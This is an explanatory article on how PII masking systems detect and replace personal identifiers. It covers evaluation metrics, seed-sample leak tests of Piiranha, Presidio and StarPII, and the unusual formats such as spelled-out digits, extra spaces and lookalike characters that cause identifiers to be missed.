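# Failures of PII masking in text: missed identifiers, leaked seed samples and the harm of exposure

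## What PII masking is and how a masking system works

Personally identifiable information (PII) is information that identifies a person, alone or in combination with other information. PII masking means finding such information in text and removing it or replacing it with a placeholder or substitute before anyone stores the text, shares it or trains a model on it. Names, email addresses and phone numbers are obvious examples, but the definition in *A Comparative Study of Light-weight Language Models for PII Masking* (2025) also includes a mother's maiden name, biometric records, and any medical, educational, financial or employment information that someone could link to an individual.

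A direct identifier, such as a full name or a passport number, identifies one person by itself. An indirect identifier, such as a birth date, a town or a job, only reduces the number of people it could be, but a few of them combined can identify one person. Gender, birth date and zip code together single out 63% to 87% of the US population, according to estimates cited in *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026). Whether an identifier is direct or indirect depends on the setting, since a birth date alone is a direct identifier in a small enough group.

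Masking also differs from anonymisation. A masked text is anonymous only if nobody can reasonably work out whom it is about. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) explain in *RAT-Bench* that text that has lost only its direct identifiers is "pseudonymous" under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and that privacy law still applies to it. So a system can mask every name and number correctly and still leave a text that identifies someone. OpenAI (2026), in the model card for its masking model Privacy Filter, calls the model "a redaction and data minimization aid" and warns users against treating its output as anonymous.

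PII masking began in medicine, where early tools combined text patterns with lists of known names to clean patient records. It has since spread to call-centre transcripts, legal texts and education forums, all of which appear in *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025). Developers of language models mask their training corpora, which now include users' chat logs, web pages and code. A newer use is masking prompts. When a company sends a customer's complaint to a hosted model, it also sends the customer's name. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that copies are then kept in the provider's systems, in application logs and in debugging traces. Masking the prompt before sending it keeps the name out of all three.

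### Detecting, deciding and replacing

OpenAI's model card gives this example: "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890." A masking system processes this text in three steps.

Detection leaves the text unchanged and produces a list of spans, each with a label and a position. For example, "Ben Morgan" is labeled a person and starts at character 0, "12 3rd St." is labeled an address and starts at character 20, and "123 456 7890" is labeled a phone number.

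The surrounding system then decides whether to mask each span, replace it, raise an alert, send it to a human reviewer or leave it alone. This decision depends more on policy than on language. Graehl (2026) observes in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* that a court judgment, a clinical note and a support ticket call for different choices. Yashwant and colleagues, whose test system summarises résumés, deliberately leave the city and state readable because the summary needs them. According to Microsoft's documentation, its open-source masking toolkit, Presidio, gives operators an allow list of terms that are never PII and a deny list of terms that always are.

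The last step is replacement. The simplest form turns the example into "[REDACTED] lives at [REDACTED]. Call him at [REDACTED]." Typed placeholders such as [PERSON] keep more of the meaning. Numbered placeholders such as [PERSON_1] also let a reader or a model tell people apart, but not perfectly. In the scheme that Yashwant and colleagues use, "Andre Kowalczyk" becomes [PERSON_1] and a later "Andre" becomes [PERSON_2], so one man appears to be two people. A system can also insert a surrogate, which is a realistic fake value. *SantaCoder* (2023), for example, replaced each email address with five random characters at example.com. If the owner of the text wants the original back later, the system can encrypt the identifiers instead.

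### Patterns and checksums

The oldest type of detector is a hand-written pattern, usually a regular expression, that describes the shape of an identifier. A pattern for ten digits with optional spaces, dots or dashes catches "123 456 7890" every time, in a fraction of a millisecond.

Many harmless numbers have the same shape as an identifier, so pattern detectors add further tests. Many official numbers carry a checksum, an arithmetic relation between the digits. The Luhn check, used for payment cards, doubles every second digit counting from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds these results to the remaining digits. A valid number gives a multiple of ten, as do about one in ten random digit strings. Detectors also look for nearby words. For India's 12-digit Aadhaar identity number, Microsoft reports high confidence only if the digits fit the pattern, the checksum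 passes and a relevant keyword appears within 300 characters. The US Social Security number has no checksum, and Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists only pattern and context for it. If a customer mistypes one digit of a 16-digit card number, the number fails the Luhn check, and a detector that requires the check leaves the other fifteen digits unmasked.

Patterns work poorly for names because a name has no fixed format. Yashwant and colleagues ran a pattern-based detector on 100 synthetic résumés containing 900 items of PII. It caught 800 and missed the 100 referees' names, one per résumé. It caught the applicants' own names only because the system had those on file. Address detection is less reliable than that result suggests. The study's street pattern requires a house number followed by one to three capitalised words, so as described it would miss "12 3rd St.", because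 "3rd" is not capitalised.

### Token classifiers

Finding an unfamiliar name requires a model that uses context. The usual approach is named-entity recognition (NER), which labels stretches of text that name people, places, dates and the like. Most NER models are token classifiers, which split the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and label each one. Presidio combines an NER model with pattern recognisers. Piiranha, which The Internet Integrity Initiative released as *piiranha-v1-detect-personal-information* (2024), is a token classifier for six languages. *StarCoder* (2023) introduced StarPII, a model for source code, by taking a model trained on code and adding a layer with six classes: names, emails, keys, passwords, IP addresses and usernames. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) later used StarPII to clean much of its training data.

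OpenAI built Privacy Filter, a PII masking model released in April 2026, from an ordinary language model that predicts the next token. It replaced the output layer that produced words with a classification layer that labels each token, and changed the attention so that the model uses the text after a token as well as the text before it. In each of the model's eight layers, a token can draw on up to 128 tokens on either side, and because the layers are stacked, information from further away can still affect its label. The model has 1.5 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time, and runs on a laptop.

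Its label set has eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, URLs, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Each category has four tags that give a token's place in a span: begin, inside, end, or single for a span of one token. These 32 combinations, plus an "outside" class for ordinary text, make 33 classes. In the example, treating each word as one token, "Ben" should get begin-person, "Morgan" end-person, "lives" and "at" outside, "12" begin-address, "3rd" inside-address and "St." end-address.

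For every token the model outputs a probability for each of the 33 classes. Simply taking the likeliest class for each token can produce nonsense. Suppose the probabilities for the first two words came out like this (the figures are invented):

| Token | begin-person | end-person | single-person | outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Morgan | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

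Taken word by word, the highest-scoring tags are begin-person for "Ben" and outside for "Morgan". That sequence is illegal because a span that begins has to end, and it would leave the surname readable. Viterbi decoding instead chooses the legal sequence with the highest overall score. Begin followed by end scores 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24. Single followed by outside, which would mask only "Ben", scores 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135. The other legal pairs score lower still, so the system masks the full name. The algorithm works from left to right and keeps only the best legal path into each tag, so it doesn't have to list every possible sequence. Privacy Filter's version also adds scores for the transitions between tags, which users can adjust to make the model mask more or less.

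A token classifier can start or end a span only at a token boundary. Graehl gives the example of a token "2." that joins the last digit of an identifier to the full stop of the sentence, so the classifier must mask both or neither. In an early audit of his own data, only 92% of the human-marked spans had both edges on token boundaries.

### Span models and prompted language models

Privacy Filter's eight categories are fixed, and changing them means training the model further. Span models avoid this by taking a list of types as input along with the text. In the original design, described in *GLiNER* (2023), the model computes a numerical representation of each type and each candidate span, then gives every pairing a score that works as a probability. With "person" and "street address" on the list, "Ben", "Ben Morgan" and "Morgan lives" would each get a score against both types, and the system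 keeps the pairings that score above a threshold. *GLiNER2-PII* (Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney, 2026) describes a version trained on 42 types, fine enough to separate a date of birth from a transaction date. It also allows spans inside spans, so an operator can mask a surname and keep the first name. The model still looks only for the types on its list, so the operator has to think of each one in advance.

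A general-purpose language model can mask PII from written instructions alone. One way is to have it rewrite the text. *PAPILLON* (2024) prints a prompt for replacing PII with "[REDACTED]" and keeping everything else word for word. In its worked example, the names Jacob and Hanisha are removed from a message about finding cover for Hanisha's maternity leave, but Jacob's role and the leave stay in. Another way is to have the model only list the PII. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, had GPT-4o return the exact PII strings and then located each one by searching the original text. The model doesn't have to count characters, but it must copy each string exactly. If it returns "Benjamin Morgan" and the text has the name in a different form, the search finds nothing and the name stays in.

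Prompted models can follow a policy that no fixed set of labels can express, but they are slow. The open-weight language models that Graehl tested ran roughly 30 to 1,100 times slower than his token classifier. Using a hosted model also means sending the unmasked text to someone else's server, which masking is often meant to prevent. OpenAI makes this argument for small models like Privacy Filter, which can run on the user's own machine.

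### Four kinds of error, and how to count them

A full miss leaves the whole identifier readable. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) gives a pair of examples, modelled on real failures, in which Presidio caught the name in "hey Olivia" but missed it in "hey olivia".

A detector can miss part of an identifier. If it marks only "123 456" in Ben Morgan's phone number, the last four digits stay in the text. Strict scoring, the convention in named entity recognition research, accepts a span only if its start and end match exactly, so a phone number masked except for its last digit gets no credit. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) instead gives credit for the share of characters covered. This is fairer to near misses, but it measures exposure only roughly, because a short surname left in the text can reveal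 more than a long piece of an address.

Mislabelling a span is often harmless if the system still masks it. Singh and Narayanan (2025), in *Unmasking the Reality of PII Masking Models*, found that detectors labelled Indian UPI payment IDs, which look like "abcd@okicici", as email addresses. If the policy masks both types, nothing leaks. But if a system masks birth dates and keeps transaction dates, it will miss a birth date labelled as a transaction date and leave it readable.

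Over-redaction means masking text that is not PII. Yashwant and colleagues had to stop their NER model from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. In the tutoring transcripts that Zhou and colleagues examined, Presidio had replaced part of the answer to a division sum with a driver's licence placeholder. In the researchers' review, 65% of the 4,648 messages that Presidio had masked were found to contain a redaction of text that was not PII.

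Three measures summarise these errors. Recall is the share of real identifiers that the system finds. Precision is the share of its detections that are real identifiers. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Suppose a text contains ten identifiers. System A marks 14 spans, nine of them correct, so its recall is 9/10 = 0.90 and its precision is 9/14 = 0.64. System B marks six spans, all of them correct, so its recall is 6/10 = 0.60 and its precision is 6/6 = 1.00. Both systems have an F1 of 0.75, although A leaves one identifier readable and B leaves four.

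For masking, A is usually the better system. A false alarm makes the text less useful, but whoever holds the original can often repair it. A missed name is very hard to take back once it has reached a published dataset or another company's logs. Zaratiana and colleagues therefore emphasize recall in their evaluation. Still, if false alarms strip the numbers from a tutoring transcript, it is little use to anyone studying how children learn mathematics, and in medical or legal work a redaction can remove the fact a reviewer needs.

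Measured precision also depends on which details a dataset labels. On a set of synthetic medical consultations, Uppala measured Privacy Filter's recall at 82% and its precision at 32%, meaning that about two in three detections were scored as false alarms. But that dataset, as OpenAI notes, labels only details about the person asking the question, so masking anyone else's name counts as a mistake.

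## Testing with planted identifiers: how many seed samples leak

To measure recall, a tester needs to know every identifier in the text. With real text, people have to mark the identifiers by hand, and the score depends on what they mark. The tester can avoid this by planting known identifiers, called seed samples, in a text, running the masking system and checking the output for them. A seed that is still readable has leaked. Because the tester invents the seeds, the test exposes nobody and can cover identifiers from many countries without the need to collect real ones.

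### How the test works

The tester first chooses what kind of seed to plant. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in multi-agent AI systems, uses three kinds. Explicit canaries are unique markers that are trivial to spot if they leak. Format-valid fakes look like real identifiers and have valid checksums where the format requires them. Natural-language facts are plausible statements that can be recognised as sensitive only from their meaning. Format-valid fakes are best for testing masking, because a masker isn't expected to hide a string that doesn't resemble a known identifier.

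Realistic fake identifiers are hard to make. Most random card numbers, for example, fail the Luhn check, and a masker that applies it will ignore them. In the synthetic training text for *pii-master-ner-m 0.3.1*, a masker for US English text, 88% of the card numbers fail the check, according to its model card. The software drops these numbers on purpose, so its F1 for cards on that text is only about 0.18, which the model card describes as correct behaviour. A tester who planted such numbers would record a leak nearly every time and learn little about how the masker handles real cards.

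The identifiers that language models generate also follow patterns. Brynjólfsson and colleagues list some, including names that recur across documents (Priya, Dmitri, Okafor) and long numbers with no repeated digit, such as 3902718456. Fewer than one in 2,700 random ten-digit numbers has this property. A masker trained on machine-written examples may have learned the same patterns, and would then do better on planted seeds than on real identifiers.

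Next, the seed needs text around it. A fixed template is the simplest option, but it makes the test easier. The résumés that Yashwant and colleagues used all had the same layout, and Presidio, with a few extra patterns, leaked none of the planted values. Another option is to insert identifiers into existing text. Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *CyberCane*, did this with 200 emails to test the masker inside their phishing detector. The surrounding text is more natural, but the inserted phrase is still a template, and they warn that their results are probably optimistic for this reason. A third option is to have a language model write the whole text, which can put the same postcode into a hospital note, a delivery complaint or a social media post.

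Language models don't always follow instructions, so the tester then checks that the seed is in the text. Otherwise a seed the model left out would count as successfully masked. The tester runs the masker on the texts that pass this check.

The last step is to search the output for the seed. The starter code for *CanaryBench* (2026), a privacy test for summaries of chat conversations, counts a leak whenever the exact planted string appears. An exact search misses a number whose spaces have become hyphens, and it counts a partly masked number as fully masked because the complete string is gone.

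More elaborate searches introduce their own errors. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested several maskers on synthetic documents and published the mistakes in the project's scoring code. One version joined the word "number" to the digits after it and so missed an NHS number that was still in the text. Fixing this raised one masker's measured leak rate from 2.5% to 4.0%. The code also wrongly counted the first name June as leaked because the word appeared elsewhere in the text, even though the masker had hidden the whole name. Hakim and colleagues met a similar problem when they had a person mark the natural identifiers in a sample of emails. Eight of 25 personal identifiers seemed to leak, but seven of the eight were mailing-list names or common words such as "details" that the masker had hidden in one place but that also appeared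 elsewhere in the email.

The definition of a leak can affect the measured leak rate as much as the choice of masker does. Beskorovainyi's main measure counts an address or an organisation as leaked only if all of it survives, and by that measure Presidio leaked something in 61% of 1,000 UK documents. If any incompletely masked value counts as a leak, the figure for the same outputs is 100%.

### Singh and Narayanan's design

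Singh and Narayanan's April 2025 test is the largest published one of this kind on general-purpose text that bears directly on Piiranha, Presidio and StarPII. It covered 16 types of PII: names, names that double as titles or place names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal codes, dates of birth, bank accounts, Indian UPI payment IDs, credit cards, passports, driving licences, vehicle registrations, tax numbers, UK National Insurance numbers, and two groups of national identity numbers. Most of the material came from India, the UK and the US, but some came from other countries, such as Polish tax numbers and the Swiss AHV pension number.

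For each type of identifier, the researchers collected three kinds of variation. Syntax variations differ in format, as bank account numbers do between banks. Linguistic variations have a second meaning, like a person's legal name that is also a book title. Representational variations use different characters, such as "@" for "a". A language model then generated more samples of each variation, and each sample, such as the postal code "209010", became a seed.

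GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote a paragraph around each seed. The prompt included the seed, the type of PII, background on the country, examples of the desired output and one of 20 random scenarios, such as healthcare or e-commerce. It also included a promise of a reward for following the instructions and a threat of a penalty for deviating from them.

The prompts asked for texts along six dimensions:

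- basic recognition, where the identifier is plainly presented
- contextual disambiguation, where the identifier could mean more than one thing
- noisy text, with typos, abbreviations and clutter like that of social media posts
- evolving and novel entities, such as partly obscured numbers and identifiers from new platforms
- cross-lingual text, in several languages or a mixture of them
- adversarial text, which tries to mislead the detector with lookalike characters or camouflage.

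Every dimension came in two versions, one that names the type of PII ("Order was delivered to Zip Code 209011") and one that doesn't ("Order was delivered to 209011").

Singh and Narayanan discarded the roughly 30% of generated texts that did not contain their seed. About 17,000 remained, which implies that GPT-4o-mini had written roughly 24,000. The discarded texts were probably not a random sample. If the model put a typo in the seed or replaced one of its letters with a lookalike, a search for the original seed would fail and they would discard the text. Many of the remaining "noisy" and "adversarial" texts may therefore contain an unaltered seed, with the errors only in the text around it, which is an easier test than the names of those dimensions imply.

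All three maskers processed all 17,000 texts, giving 51,000 outputs. Each output listed the strings the masker had marked, with a label for each. The researchers searched that list for the seed.

### How often the maskers found nothing

The list was empty in 28% of the 51,000 outputs, meaning the masker found no PII of any kind. The table gives this percentage for each masker and dimension. In each cell, the first figure is for texts that name the type of PII and the second is for texts that don't.

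| Dimension | Piiranha | Presidio | StarPII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic recognition | 22 / 39 | 3 / 12 | 54 / 91 |
| Contextual disambiguation | 35 / 56 | 9 / 21 | 71 / 98 |
| Noisy text | 7 / 12 | 1 / 3 | 26 / 56 |
| Evolving and novel entities | 9 / 21 | 1 / 6 | 33 / 70 |
| Cross-lingual text | 21 / 39 | 0.9 / 1 | 36 / 79 |
| Adversarial text | 19 / 24 | 4 / 7 | 69 / 81 |

The maskers differ widely. The twelve figures in each column average about 6% for Presidio, 25% for Piiranha and 64% for StarPII.

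Leaving out the type of PII made things worse in all 18 pairs, often by a factor of two or more. The true effect may be larger, because Singh and Narayanan didn't verify that GPT-4o-mini had kept the type out of the second version. Hakim and colleagues found a similar effect, but only for some identifiers. They planted each one twice, once after a cue such as "My SSN is" and once without. Their masker caught 94.4% of names after a cue and 79.8% without. The cue made no difference for email addresses, phone numbers, card numbers and three other structured types, all of which the masker removed every time. It caught slightly more street addresses without a cue (83.0% against 77.2%). These results are roughly what one would expect, because the masker finds names with a model that uses context and the structured types with patterns.

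The results vary just as widely by type of PII. Piiranha's rate of empty outputs was highest for vehicle registrations (61.4%), followed by passports (47.4%), the main group of national identity numbers (35.6%), credit cards (34.3%) and phone numbers (33.7%). It was 10.1% for names and 2.0% for email addresses. Presidio's rate exceeded 10% only for credit cards (18.1%).

Singh and Narayanan attribute the high rates to training data that lacks variety and to outdated formats. Credit card numbers can have from 12 to 19 digits, while detectors tend to look for 16 in groups of four. This explanation is plausible for Piiranha, which The Internet Integrity Initiative trained on a dataset from the AI4Privacy project. Presidio's trouble with cards may have another cause. Presidio validates checksums, and a language model that makes up a card number will usually get the checksum wrong. Singh and Narayanan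 don't report how many of their fake cards pass the Luhn check, so the 18.1% could overstate the risk to real cards, though it would still be relevant to real cards with a mistyped digit.

### From empty outputs to leaked seeds

An empty output, a leaked seed and a misclassified seed are easy to confuse. Take an invented text, "Meera's order was delivered to 209011", with the postal code as the seed. A masker could respond in four ways:

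| The masker marks | Empty output? | Seed leaked? | Seed misclassified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | yes | yes | no |
| "Meera" as a person | no | yes | no |
| "209011" as a phone number | no | no, if the policy masks phone numbers | yes |
| "209011" as a postal code | no | no, if the policy masks postal codes | no |

Every text in the study contained a seed, so every empty output means a seed leaked, whatever the masking policy. The 28% is a lower bound on the share of seeds that leaked, because it leaves out cases where the masker found something else but missed the seed, as in the second row. Singh and Narayanan checked whether each masker had found the seed, but they published no table of the results, so the real rate could be slightly or far above 28%.

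The bound also applies only to this pool of three maskers, and StarPII accounts for about two thirds of the empty outputs. StarPII was a strange choice for delivery notes and medical messages. BigCode's *PII dataset*, the collection behind it, consists of 12,099 samples of code in 31 programming languages, and most of the 16 seed types match none of the model's six labels. As a result, StarPII returned nothing for between 63% and 88% of the texts for twelve of the types, compared with 22% to 26% for email addresses, UPI IDs (which look like email addresses) and the two groups of names. The other two maskers returned nothing for about 15% of texts on average. This approximation gives each dimension equal weight, because the study doesn't say how many texts each one had. The same method gives an average of 32% for all three maskers, rather than 28%.

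Whether to count leaks of types that a masker doesn't support depends on the purpose. Beskorovainyi reports both figures for OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which has no label for organisations. The model leaked at least one identifier in 81% of the UK documents, but in only 33% when leaked organisations weren't counted. The higher figure matters to someone who needs organisations masked, while the lower one better reflects how well the model masks the types it supports. Similarly, StarPII's 64% is a good reason not to use it on ordinary prose, but weak evidence of how it performs on code.

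In the table of dimensions, all three maskers returned fewer empty outputs on noisy text than on basic text. When the text named the PII type, Piiranha's share fell from 22% to 7%. This is odd, because typos and clutter don't normally help a detector. The likeliest explanation is that the texts contained other PII besides the seed. GPT-4o-mini added names, places and contact details to suit the scenario, and probably added more of them when imitating an email or a social media post than when writing a plain sentence. The more identifiers a text contains, the more likely a masker is to find at least one, which makes the output non-empty even if the seed leaks. The filtering of damaged seeds would also make the results on noisy text look better. Noisy text may therefore have leaked as many seeds as basic text, or more.

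The same thing could explain the surprisingly good results for some types of identifier. Piiranha returned nothing for only 0.7% of the texts about postal codes, although a six-digit code on its own is very ambiguous. Postal codes tend to appear next to a street, a town and a name, and the masker may have marked those.

Presidio's 6% needs particular caution because a masker that marks a lot of text will seldom return an empty list. Every text in the test contained PII, so a program that marked every word would have scored a perfect 0%. Beskorovainyi, who develops a rival masker, scored Presidio value by value in the UK documents. It fully covered 92.5% of structured identifiers, such as card and NHS numbers, but only 58.5% of names, addresses and organisations. Those documents included deliberate noise and awkward formats, so the figures can't be applied to Singh and Narayanan's texts, but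 they show that a masker can find many identifiers in a document and still leave many values readable.

### Mislabelled seeds

Singh and Narayanan also report that the maskers "failed to correctly classify the PII in 67% of test cases". This figure can't be added to the 28% to give a failure rate of 95%, because the two aren't shares of the same total. On texts that required disambiguation and didn't name the type, StarPII found nothing in 98% of cases and misclassified the seed in 93.2%. The 93.2% only makes sense as a share of the few texts in which StarPII found something. The researchers' description of the table supports this reading, since it refers to seeds that a masker had detected but labelled wrongly.

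If the 67% is a share of detected seeds, the maskers correctly labelled about a third of the seeds they detected. They found something in 72% of outputs, so they can have detected the seed in at most 72%. They therefore detected the seed and labelled it correctly in at most about 24% of all outputs.

It is not a leak rate, because a system can still mask a seed that it mislabels. Singh and Narayanan list errors such as bank accounts labelled as phone numbers, dates or people, and credit cards labelled as locations. Beskorovainyi counts a value as hidden if marked spans of any type cover it. Singh and Narayanan didn't test a specific masking policy, so their results can't show how many of the misclassified seeds would have stayed readable.

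Much of the mislabelling was also unavoidable. StarPII has no label for a passport or tax number, so it can't classify one correctly even when it finds it. StarPII and Presidio both had misclassification rates averaging about 87% across the dimensions, compared with 46% for Piiranha. Piiranha's average includes a rate of exactly 100% for ambiguous texts that didn't name the type, while its other eleven rates were between 30% and 52%. The researchers don't explain the 100% rate, which could be an error in the data.

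Naming the type of PII had a large effect on the number of empty outputs but little effect on the labels. Singh and Narayanan conclude that the mislabelling comes from a lack of variety in the training data and not just from context. For StarPII, the missing labels explain the mislabelling more simply.

### What download counts can show

To suggest the scale of the problem, Singh and Narayanan report that users had downloaded Piiranha more than 300,000 times and StarPII more than 580,000 times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They describe the result as privacy exposure and call on developers to disclose such weaknesses in their model cards.

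Downloads are a poor measure of exposure. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the site counts every web request for certain files in a model's repository, usually a small configuration file, including requests only for information about the file. One server can add hundreds of downloads by fetching the model each time it restarts, and a company that downloads the model once may run it on millions of messages. Some people will have downloaded StarPII to clean code, where the results on ordinary prose don't apply, and others will have tried a model once and deleted it.

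Multiplying 580,000 downloads by a 64% failure rate would therefore give a meaningless number. An estimate of how many people a masker has exposed would have to start from the texts it processed, the identifiers it left in them and who could read the output. It would also have to include people whom a reader could identify even after every seed in a text was masked, a risk that Krčo and colleagues measure in *RAT-Bench*.

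## Identifiers written in unexpected forms

People can read a phone number whether it appears in digits, in words or across two lines, but a masking system may fail to recognise it, for reasons that depend on the system's method. A pattern matches only the formats its author listed. A checksum test rejects mistyped numbers. A token classifier learns from example text instead of a fixed list of formats, and in that text "Johnson" is usually one or two tokens. If someone replaces the first "o" with the identical-looking Cyrillic letter, the name splits into pieces, perhaps "J", the Cyrillic letter and "hnson", that rarely occur in the names the classifier learned from.

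### Card numbers, payment IDs and phone numbers

Detectors differ on what counts as a card number. Cisco's technical note on its email filter lists 16 digits in four groups of four, 15 digits grouped 4-6-5 for American Express, and 14 digits grouped 4-6-4 for Diners Club. Any separator must be the same throughout, so "4111 1111-1111 1111" doesn't match. Microsoft's *Credit card number* gives a range of 14 to 19 digits for its Purview compliance software, while Microsoft's range for Presidio is 12 to 19. A 19-digit card number therefore fits both Microsoft definitions but not Cisco's, and a 12-digit one fits only Presidio's.

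Detecting a wider range of written forms produces more false alarms. Computers often record the time as a 13-digit count of milliseconds, which can pass the Luhn check by chance. Presidio flagged some of these timestamps as card numbers until its developers changed the detector in July 2025, according to Presidio's *Changelog* (2026).

Masking tools also miss identifiers because of formatting. In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) filled templates with synthetic identifiers to make 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation and similar faults. Presidio's recall on card numbers fell from 0.90 on the tidy texts to 0.70 on the messy ones. Zafar and Nowaczyk attribute the drop to odd spacing and missing separators.

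One way to avoid missing mistyped numbers is to leave the checksum for later. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, trained a detector to mark "1234-5678-9012-3456" whenever the text labels it as a card number, although its Luhn total is 64, which fails the check. This makes sense for masking, because a number that the writer calls a card number probably is one, perhaps mistyped.

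Singh and Narayanan observed that a detector can mistake an Indian UPI payment ID such as "abcd@okicici" for an email address, which still hides the ID. Presidio's list of supported types doesn't include UPI IDs, so it can mask one only through such a mistake. A stricter email pattern that requires a dot and an ending such as "com" after the @ sign is more accurate, but it leaves the ID readable. A UPI ID can also contain the owner's phone number. In "9876543210@okicici" (an invented example), a phone pattern might mark the ten digits and leave only "@okicici".

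Hsu and Berlin found that detectors mislabelled other identifiers, which matters if a filter blocks tax numbers but only monitors phone numbers. In a German sentence asking someone for a card number to pay a diploma fee, one detector labelled the number as a tax number and another labelled it as a phone number. A detector also mistook the French driving licence number IP8QGH7J85 for an IP address.

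Phone numbers vary even more. Take the invented number 212-555-0123, and a pattern for ten digits with optional spaces, dots or dashes between them and no other digit directly before or after:

| Written as | What the pattern marks |
|---|---|
| 212-555-0123 | the whole number |
| +12125550123 | nothing, because there are eleven digits in a row |
| 212-555-0123x84895 | the first ten digits, leaving the extension |
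| two one two, five five five, zero one two three | nothing |

Real detectors have similar gaps. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) adds a separate pattern for phone numbers that start with +1, because WIMBD, an earlier set of patterns for searching training data, didn't detect them. It also adds one for IPv6 addresses, the newer and longer kind of IP address, which WIMBD missed too. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Presidio missed phone numbers with extensions, such as "+1-766-693-8011x84895". At its default setting, Presidio's phone detector has also missed numbers joined to the preceding word, as in "call2125550123".

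### National formats

A pattern for one country's numbers rarely fits another's. According to a reply to sadathknorket in *presidio sometimes misses very crucial information such telephone number*, Presidio searches for phone numbers from some countries but not all. In Microsoft's *Can not detect US/UK phone number as PII* (2025), a support moderator tells a user that Microsoft's cloud detector may miss phone numbers in unrecognised formats and that its prebuilt models don't support Italian driving licence or VAT numbers.

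A tool may also not search by default for every type of identifier it supports. Microsoft's documentation for Presidio includes India's Aadhaar number, but default installations haven't searched for it since July 2025. To reduce false alarms, the developers switched off 11 country-specific detectors by default: five for Indian identifiers, four for Australian ones, and one each for Singapore and Spain. Operators who know they need these detectors can switch them back on. Singh and Narayanan published their test before this change, so a default installation may now do worse on Indian numbers than their results suggest.

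The patterns themselves contain mistakes. According to the changelog, the Aadhaar detector did not support spaces, hyphens and colons between the digits until September 2025, although the card prints the number in groups of four. An error in the pattern for Italian driving licences caused missed matches until March 2026.

A number's national format can be strong evidence of what the number is, if the detector knows the format. Hsu and Berlin discuss a French sentence that asks for "your 756.0754.6599.08" without saying what the number is. It has the format of a Swiss AHV number. GPT-5 Mini, which they used to label their data, left it unlabelled for lack of context. Two newer models that reviewed the decision, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, both marked it as needing a label.

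### Spaces, spelled-out digits and line breaks

OpenAI's model card for Privacy Filter includes tests on identifiers in non-standard forms, which also appear in RAT-Bench. OpenAI's researchers had language models write texts in which the identifiers have unusual spelling or layout. The table orders the results by recall.

| Form of the identifier | Texts | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| extra or unusual spaces | 270 | 0.631 | 0.699 |
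| digits written as words | 156 | 0.674 | 0.715 |
| phonetic alphabet ("charlie" for C) | 115 | 0.694 | 0.273 |
| line breaks | 219 | 0.812 | 0.453 |
| lookalike characters or symbols | 247 | 0.907 | 0.824 |
| emoji in place of a symbol | 31 | 0.935 | 0.906 |
| very short name ("J. Lin") | 24 | 0.958 | 0.885 |
| emoji in place of a word | 46 | 0.962 | 0.949 |
| "at" and "dot" spelled out | 85 | 0.976 | 0.561 |

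If each text counts as one trial, the margins of error on the three lowest figures are about six to eight percentage points either way, so any of the three could be the hardest. The gap between them and lookalike characters is too large to be chance. The gap may exist because a swapped letter disturbs one or two tokens and leaves the rest of the name intact, while extra spaces break up the whole identifier.

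The forms also apply to different types of PII. Only email and web addresses contain an "at" or a "dot" to spell out, while digits written as words occur mainly in phone and account numbers. Some of the difference in recall may therefore come from the type of identifier. OpenAI also doesn't report recall on the same texts with the identifiers in their usual form, so the table can't show how much of each shortfall the formatting caused.

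Still, the results matter for some common uses of masking, such as phone call transcripts. These may well contain digits as words, and callers often spell out an email address with a phonetic alphabet. Privacy Filter's recall on both is below 0.7. It does clearly better than patterns on addresses written with "at" and "dot". In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio couldn't detect "eugenewalker at example dot com" as an email address because its pattern requires an @ sign.

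OpenAI's example of a line-break error is a LinkedIn address spread over five lines: "https://", "www.linkedin.com/", "in/", "marissa." and "carter-1987". Privacy Filter should mark all five as one URL, but it marks "marissa" and "carter-1987" as two separate people and leaves the first three lines unmarked. Scored by category, this is one missed URL and two false alarms. With typed placeholders, the masked text would read "https:// www.linkedin.com/ in/ [PERSON]. [PERSON]", which still hides whose page it is. But if the address had ended in "mc1987", which looks less like a name, the model might have left it in the text, and a reader could have reassembled the address.

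The same thing helps explain the very low precision on the phonetic alphabet. "Charlie" and "Oscar" are also first names, and OpenAI notes that the model mistakes them for people. One test sentence spells out an email address that begins "charlie.oscar.lima.echo", which stands for "cole". A masker that removed only the two words that look like names would leave "lima" and "echo", which are half of the username.

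An identifier can also be part of a longer one, such as an IP address inside a URL. Hsu and Berlin found that Nemotron-PII, a synthetic dataset from NVIDIA, labels such URLs only as URLs. NVIDIA's GLiNER model, trained on that dataset, largely misses the IP addresses inside them. Masking every URL would also hide these IP addresses, but a company that masks IP addresses and keeps URLs for debugging would leave the ones inside URLs in its logs.

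Zafar and Nowaczyk compared how three types of system handle messy text. Across the seven kinds of messy text combined, recall fell from 0.85 to 0.71 for spaCy, a widely used NER tool, from 0.89 to 0.78 for Presidio, and from 0.92 to 0.79 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small prompted language model. They scored spaCy only on names and locations. Qwen handled typos best, with an F1 of 0.87 against 0.66 for Presidio and 0.52 for spaCy, probably because its training data contained many misspelled words.

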